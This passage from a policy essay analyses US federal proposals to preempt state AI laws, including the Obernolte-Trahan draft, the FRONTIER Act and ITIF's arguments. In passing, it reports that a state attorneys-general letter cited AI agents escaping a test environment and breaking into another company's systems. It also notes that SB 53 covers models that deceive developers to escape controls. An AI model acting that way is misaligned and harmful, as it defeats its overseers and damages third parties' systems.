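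According to the company Tech Jacks Solutions, the framework recommended that Congress preempt "unduly burdensome" state AI laws. Congress would still have had to decide which laws met that description. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that technology companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal, while state legislators objected that it would stop them from enforcing safety and discrimination rules. The conflict was not strictly partisan, because Republican states had also passed AI laws.

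Blackburn's draft bill of the same month would override some state AI laws but leave states some of their consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Blackburn had earlier opposed preemption without protections, and was now proposing preemption in exchange for them.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the first FRONTIER Act

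In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill proposing the kind of exchange Bullock had described. Their 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would bar state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The ban would end three years after enactment. It would not apply to generally applicable laws, court-made remedies such as negligence suits, or laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office.

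Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft came with federal rules. They mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance and the adequacy of their plans.

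Some of these duties would also apply to smaller frontier developers. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations. The summary gives an end date for the preemption but not for the federal rules. If the rules outlasted the preemption, states could not go beyond them in regulating model development for three years, but could add stricter requirements after that.

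The draft does not fully replace the state laws it would preempt. In a document cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office acknowledges that the draft would preempt AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. The closest provision in Obernolte's summary is a pilot program to design a template for documenting models. Trahan's office also describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," but Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between federalizing a law and preempting it.

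The draft did not fully satisfy either side. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful overall because its preemption was so broad.

In July the sponsors moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill preempts state law only on three subjects that it regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill also protects state laws on minors and on states' own purchases of AI. The summary mentions no end date for the preemption, and it is unclear about whether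 existing laws would be preempted. It says the bill bars states from imposing "new" obligations, but it also names California's SB 53, which is already in force, as one of the laws the bill is aimed at.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### ITIF's advice in June 2026

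ITIF supported the broadest of these proposals. In a June 2026 statement by Johnson, ITIF called Congress's removal of the ten-year moratorium a mistake and welcomed the White House's plans as a chance to correct it. Johnson argued that preemption would prevent fragmented regulation and help the United States compete in AI, while existing laws flexible enough to govern AI would still apply.

Johnson was responding to a report that Blackburn was negotiating with the White House. In return for preemption, the administration would help advance three bills: the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors; the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to check users' ages; and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Johnson considered all three flawed and advised Congress to preempt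 state AI laws "on its own" while it continued to work on the three bills.

Much of this is consistent with the 2024 report. Johnson had already proposed a moratorium on state children's safety laws before Congress had agreed on federal ones, so stopping the states first was not a new idea. The criticism of the NO FAKES Act also does not contradict Johnson's earlier request for a federal right of publicity, since an organization can support a federal law on a subject while opposing a particular bill.

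The AI moratorium that ITIF wanted Congress to keep would have lasted twice as long as the ban on state children's safety laws and, unlike that ban, included no commission to draft a federal replacement. Johnson had not asked for a moratorium on state privacy laws.

Johnson also conceded in 2024 that a patchwork is sometimes better than no regulation. That is consistent with a moratorium on state AI laws that sets no federal rules only if existing laws already regulate AI well enough. ITIF asserted that they do in a short press statement in June, but gave little argument for it. The claim is more plausible for harms that old laws already forbid, such as fraud, than for duties that exist only in the new AI laws.

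Passing preemption separately was probably politically unrealistic. The version without protections had lost 99 to 1, and Blackburn was asking for the bills Johnson wanted to detach in return for preemption. Johnson's statement does not rule out pairing preemption with federal AI rules, which Obernolte and Trahan were attempting that month.

### What the proposals would have done to two state laws

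Colorado's 2024 AI law and California's SB 53 show why the wording matters. Colorado's law covers AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. As passed, it requires companies that use such systems to assess the systems' risks and notify the people affected, and requires developers to give those companies documentation. Colorado postponed the law, which had not taken effect as of March 2026. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

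| Proposal | Colorado's law, as passed in 2024 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for the rest of the ten years |
| Senate five-year version, June 2025 | Probably unenforceable if the pause bound Colorado | Probably unenforceable if the pause bound California |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Mostly untouched; some developer duties in doubt | Preempted for three years; similar federal rules instead |
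| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Untouched | Main duties targeted; employee protections probably kept |

The House moratorium would have covered both laws because both single out AI. Colorado could still have used its ordinary civil rights law against a biased hiring system, but a rejected applicant who never learned that software had made the decision would have had little reason to complain. Blocking SB 53 would have left a larger gap, because ordinary law punishes many harms after the fact but does not generally require an AI developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The exception for criminal penalties would not have covered SB 53, which relies on civil penalties.

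Colorado might have argued that its AI law fell under the Senate version's exemption for laws on unfair or deceptive practices, because it treats a violation as an unfair trade practice. But if the exemption covered only generally applicable laws, as R Street believed, the argument would probably have failed, because the duties in Colorado's law apply only to AI.

The June 2026 draft treats the two laws differently because Colorado's mainly regulates the use of AI and California's mainly regulates its development. That distinction is not always clear, since many state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, place duties on both developers and users or require documents before a system is released. A court could see Colorado's documentation rule, for example, as a condition for selling a system, which the draft allows, or as a rule about how a company builds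 and tests one, which the draft forbids.

The draft would have replaced SB 53 with rules that were stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It kept California's deadlines for reporting incidents and added audits every six months. But it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, which SB 53 covers, and it did not require companies to tell employees about their right to report violations or to give them an anonymous internal channel. The July bill restored a version of the deception rule. It dropped the draft's employee protections, but its preemption clause did not cover that subject, so California's protections would probably have survived.

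### The position in December 2026

The bills now before Congress no longer try to override stricter state laws. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, and two stronger proposals followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

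- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent auditors.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

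None of the three preempts stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. SB 53 would still apply wherever it is stricter than the federal rules. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium and co-led the first FRONTIER Act. He is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

A federal floor of this kind is far from what ITIF has asked for. Companies would have to follow new federal rules, some of them strict, and could still face different rules in each state. The floor would reduce the patchwork of state laws only if states decided the federal rules were enough and stopped adding their own.

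The November midterm elections made a return to the 2025 approach less likely. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Republicans will no longer be able to put a moratorium into a budget bill by themselves. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but sees a chance of a federal standard. Any such law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In 2024, Johnson expected this kind of divided government to produce balanced and lasting laws. Preemption could still return as part of a deal, since the White House wants it and Democrats want rules for developers. The current bills expire with this Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

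## The case for state authority and ITIF's replies

Defenders of state authority have mostly argued against particular bills or against preemption in general, and seldom against ITIF's 2024 report. In that report, Johnson answers several of their objections for digital policy as a whole. In November 2025, when Congress was again considering preemption, Castro answered 15 questions about AI alone in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*.

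Johnson attributes some of the opposition to partisanship, since Democrats may prefer California's laws to a compromise in Congress and Republicans may prefer those of Texas. Partisanship doesn't explain why some Republicans opposed preemption while their own party controlled Washington. Jonathan Skrmetti, the Tennessee Attorney General, warned that the 2025 moratorium would guarantee "repeated violations" of Americans' privacy, consumer protection and antitrust laws. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed a House bill on children's online safety because it would broadly preempt state laws, according to *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act*, a release from the National Association of Attorneys General. More than a dozen were Republicans, even though House Republicans backed the bill, as a Reuters story in the Miami Herald noted. Attorneys general also have their own interest in opposing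 preemption, since it would remove laws they enforce.

### Experiment and speed

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." State legislators and civil society groups made the same argument in a comment published by EPIC (2025). Under this argument, other states or Congress can copy a state policy that works, while the harm from a failed policy is limited to the state that tried it.

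States can also act sooner than Congress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, wrote in 2022 that the last comparable chance to pass a federal privacy law had come in 2011, before the Apple Watch existed. Illinois regulated biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, in 2008, and Texas, Washington state and New York City followed. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* makes the same point about AI. By November 2025, states had laws on deepfakes, voter deception and software that sets rents.

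Castro's reply relies on Brandeis's condition that the rest of the country bears no risk. Castro argues that state experiments are fine in schools or housing, but that a design rule for an AI model sold nationwide affects people in every state. Castro also thinks hasty laws are a greater danger than delay, and points out that the European Union is trying to undo parts of its AI law before all of it takes effect.

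The reply works well for rules about how companies build models. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, also conclude that model development is a national market where uniform rules make sense. But they think states are well placed to regulate many uses of AI, such as software that evaluates mortgage applications. The ten areas in Johnson's report also differ in how much one state's rules affect people in other states. A state's design code for children's websites can change what children see everywhere, while its rules on alcohol delivery mostly affect deliveries to its own residents.

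The states' record on AI also looks less reckless than Castro suggests. Legislators were learning from one another, as Brandeis envisioned. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broad safety bill, in 2024, and the state passed the lighter SB 53 a year later. Engine, a group that represents startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that New York then amended its own law to resemble SB 53 and that Illinois followed in 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's AI law, and Texas narrowed its version before passing it.

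Congress has occasionally let one state keep experimenting while overriding the rules of the others. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. When other states considered their own limits, carmakers asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let California alone apply for a waiver. Carmakers could live with two standards, although a single market would have only one.

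### Floors and ceilings

EFF was writing about the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that would have preempted most state privacy laws. Illinois could have kept its biometric law, which requires consent and lets individuals sue, but no other state could have passed an identical one. EFF wanted a federal floor like HIPAA, the health privacy law. It also argued that a federal ceiling, even one stricter than today's state laws, stops states from responding to products that don't exist yet.

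State officials said much the same about the SECURE Data Act four years later. In *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), state attorneys general asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling." California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), called the bill "substantially weaker for consumers." According to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill*, the officials warned that the bill could also displace public registries of data brokers and laws that protect the home addresses of judges and police officers.

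Castro concedes that a federal AI standard might be weaker than state law: "Maybe the federal standard ends up stronger, maybe not." The defense is that Congress, unlike the states, has to weigh national security, competitiveness and the country's position relative to China. This is a fair argument about the most advanced AI models, but it applies less well to the subjects of the 2024 report, few of which have much to do with national security. Protecting police officers' home addresses online, for example, has little to do with national security or competitiveness.

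ITIF could make a better reply: a federal floor cannot produce a single market because states are free to add to it, as they did after HIPAA. The choice is then how much state protection to give up for uniformity, which depends on how strong the federal rules are. Fitzgerald objected to the SECURE Data Act for this reason, since it combined weak rules with broad preemption.

Food labeling shows how Congress can pair preemption with strong federal rules. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Johnson would give state attorneys general a similar role in enforcing privacy rules, but wants those rules to be light.

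Federal rules that preempt state law could also be stricter than ITIF would like. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame two national regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, for slowing innovation. By September 2026, some state officials were asking for strict federal rules on AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes a letter in which 26 attorneys general requested federal oversight of safety testing, partly because OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The attorneys general also wanted states to keep their power to oversee the industry.

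### Preemption without a federal replacement

If Congress blocks state laws and passes nothing in their place, some harms may go unregulated. Castro answers that existing laws cover many of them, and that Congress has begun to act, for example by passing the Take It Down Act. But that Act left state laws in place, which shows that Congress can set a national rule without preempting them.

The claim about existing law is partly right. An employer who discriminates breaks the law, as Castro says, "whether it makes those decisions using AI, Excel, or a dartboard." But Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a critique of the White House's March 2026 framework, describes lawsuits in which AI developers argue that existing law does not make them liable. Families have sued chatbot developers under ordinary negligence and product liability law after suicides and violence. The developers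 reply that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. The cases will support Castro if judges reject these defenses, but if judges accept them, a state limited to generally applicable laws could close the gap only by changing the rules for other services too.

Castro also argues that preemption would force both sides to negotiate. Advocates of regulation can now avoid Congress and take their bills to the friendliest state legislature. His argument has some merit, since a group that has won in California has less reason to accept a weaker national law.

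Fu and Phillips-Robins, however, find that Congress "does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement," and that working out the replacement often helps show which state laws to preempt. Deals that pair preemption with federal rules become likely when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. That fear led food manufacturers and carmakers to ask for national standards, and EFF thinks it also made technology companies more open to a federal privacy law. Preempting the states first would remove that pressure, because companies would already have what they wanted most. Their allies would then need only 41 Senate votes to block new federal rules.

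The five-year sunset clause in ITIF's moratorium on children's safety laws would give companies some reason to bargain as the deadline approached, which could restore some of the pressure. Castro doesn't mention a deadline in his answers on AI.

Airline deregulation is the best precedent for preempting states without writing new rules. In 1978 Congress cut back its own controls on airlines and barred states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" so that they could not bring back the controls it was removing. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, the Supreme Court treated that ban as valid because it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of such state rules. Leaving a matter to the market can therefore be a legitimate national policy.

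But the airline law came after about forty years of federal control over fares and routes, so Congress knew what it was giving up, and the law left federal safety regulation in place. The 2025 AI moratorium followed no comparable period of federal regulation. It would have blocked state safety rules along with economic ones, at a time when the federal government had no general safety regime for AI models.

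### The number of state AI laws

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures, but few of those bills become laws that directly regulate AI companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of 1,200 bills and of fifty states "going in fifty different directions." *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, reports that states considered 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136, of which 26 directly regulated AI companies.

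Hayden then examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, or 12 percent, placed specific duties on those who develop AI, those who deploy it, or both. Those 33 came from just 12 states, including some Republican ones. The share that binds developers alone must be smaller. The 276 laws include 82 on deepfakes and 43 budget measures, such as money for AI courses at public universities.

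Counts like these depend on what qualifies as an AI law. The *State Technology Policy Report 2025* from NYU's CSMaP found 159 enacted in 2025, while Hayden cites 136. A small count also doesn't prove a small burden, because one California law can matter more to a developer than all 43 budget measures.

Hayden goes further and sees a national consensus in these laws on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability. This is a less convincing answer to ITIF, because states can share a goal and still set different requirements. All fifty states require companies to report data breaches, but their definitions of a breach differ. New York's frontier AI law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, but it still has to know both laws. Hayden also accepts that narrow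 preemption could be useful.

The evidence so far is against Castro's picture of "50 conflicting rulebooks" for AI developers. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins called the threat of conflicting laws on model development plausible but unrealized. The three big frontier AI laws that states have passed since then share a template. Engine, the startup group, still objects to them because rules designed for the largest developers can raise costs for small companies that build on those developers' models. Since Engine objects to what the rules require, a federal law with the same text would not resolve its complaint.

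### Fifty rulebooks or one strict state

ITIF claims both that companies must comply with fifty sets of rules and that, if California or Texas passes strict laws, "most companies will simply implement them nationwide." For any single rule, these claims are nearly mutually exclusive, because a company that gives everyone the protections California requires doesn't need a separate product for each state.

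The ITIF report gives examples of how companies respond to differing state laws. After a breach, a company may have to work out whom to notify, and when, under each state's law, which takes staff time and adds legal fees. California's net neutrality law banned "sponsored data," an arrangement in which other companies paid for the data that AT&T's customers used on their services. AT&T then stopped offering it outside California as well, so people in other states lost a free service because of a law their own legislators hadn't passed. Some companies avoided Illinois, or withheld certain services there, because of lawsuits under its biometric law.

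The difference matters because the two problems have different remedies. Any uniform federal rule would reduce the cost of following many rulebooks, even a rule as strict as California's. But it would have helped AT&T's customers only if it was more lenient than California's. So when ITIF complains about the strictest state, it is arguing for lighter regulation or objecting that the wrong legislature made the choice. The objection has some force, since Texans cannot vote out California's legislators. But both complaints are separate from the cost of differing rules. An estimate that counts the cost to companies of every state's restrictions, as ITIF's 2022 study did, should not also assume that companies follow one strict rule everywhere.

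Both costs can still arise at once, because a company may follow California on one subject and vary its product on another. Sometimes there is no strictest rule to follow. Castro imagines liberal and conservative states each trying to dictate how chatbots discuss abortion or race. If one state required an answer that another prohibited, a company would have to offer different versions or leave one of the states. This is the strongest argument for a single national rule, but it doesn't apply to laws that merely differ.

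Congress can override a single outlier state law. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions for such intervention from this case: the state's rule is unusual, badly designed, and likely to become the national standard. In 2025 they thought Colorado's AI law arguably met the first two but not the third. A Fox News opinion piece makes a similar argument from the right. It calls the California and Colorado approach harmful to small developers, but asks Congress for narrow limits on such laws and defends other states' freedom to experiment.

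### Why uniformity depends on Congress

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made it much harder for companies to get courts to stop one state from setting rules for the rest. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down some state laws that interfere with interstate commerce even if Congress has not acted. The case concerned California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very tight confinement. The state imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost of compliance fell on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the farmers' challenge, and no justice accepted that large effects outside a state are enough by themselves to make its law invalid.

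An AI developer that sued over a California law's effect on its national product would face the same problem. It could still win if the law favored California companies. Most of the justices also left some room for claims that a law's burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, though such claims are hard to prove. The lawsuits President Trump ordered in December 2025 face the same obstacle where they rely on the Commerce Clause. Congress does not, because it can regulate interstate commerce directly.

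### Use and development

Castro proposes letting states regulate how people use AI, but not how companies develop it. Castro notes that states require cyclists to wear helmets but "don't regulate the physical design of bicycles." The comparison leaves out that a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, sets design standards for bicycles, including their brakes. AI models had no equivalent federal regulator when Castro wrote.

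Castro is also inconsistent about whether states can regulate uses of AI. In one answer, he says they can and gives schools and police as examples. In another, he rejects AI-specific laws that protect people "only if a robot wrongs them." A law that makes employers tell applicants when AI evaluates their interviews regulates a use and applies only to AI, so it would be allowed under his first answer but apparently not under his second.

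The 2025 moratorium did not follow Castro's line either. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, assessed what the House and Senate texts of that spring would have done to 16 state laws. Haykel wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and judged that six of the laws would likely be void, eight possibly and two probably not. Some of those most at risk concern only the use of AI:

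| State law | What it regulates | Void under the moratorium? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI in job interviews | Use by employers | Likely |
| Illinois, AI in employment decisions | Use by employers | Likely |
| Utah, disclosure of generative AI | Use by businesses | Likely |
| Maine, facial surveillance by officials | Use by government | Possibly |
| New Hampshire, AI in state agencies | Use by government | Unlikely |
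| California, summaries of training data | Development | Likely |

Haykel's results show that the moratorium would have blocked laws of the kind Castro would leave to the states. She chose the laws as illustrations, so the results don't show what share of all state AI laws was at risk. Police use is one of Castro's examples of a state matter, but the moratorium might have blocked even Maine's law on it, because that law restricts contracts with outside companies and so could count as regulating interstate commerce. In June 2026, ITIF still said that Congress had been wrong to drop the moratorium.

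A better-drafted law could follow the line between development and use more closely, but courts would still face borderline cases, such as the documentation rule in Colorado's AI law. Just Security points out that the line is even less clear for AI agents that adjust themselves while they work. Many harms that appear in use begin with a developer's design choices, so a state that can regulate only use may be unable to address the cause.

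Protecting only generally applicable laws creates a similar problem. Some states require employers to audit hiring software for racial and gender bias. The audit requirement applies only to software, although the discrimination ban behind it applies to every employer. Just Security notes that the White House framework leaves unclear whether a court should look at the ban or the audit requirement. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by listing the subjects it wants to preempt, as the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act did.
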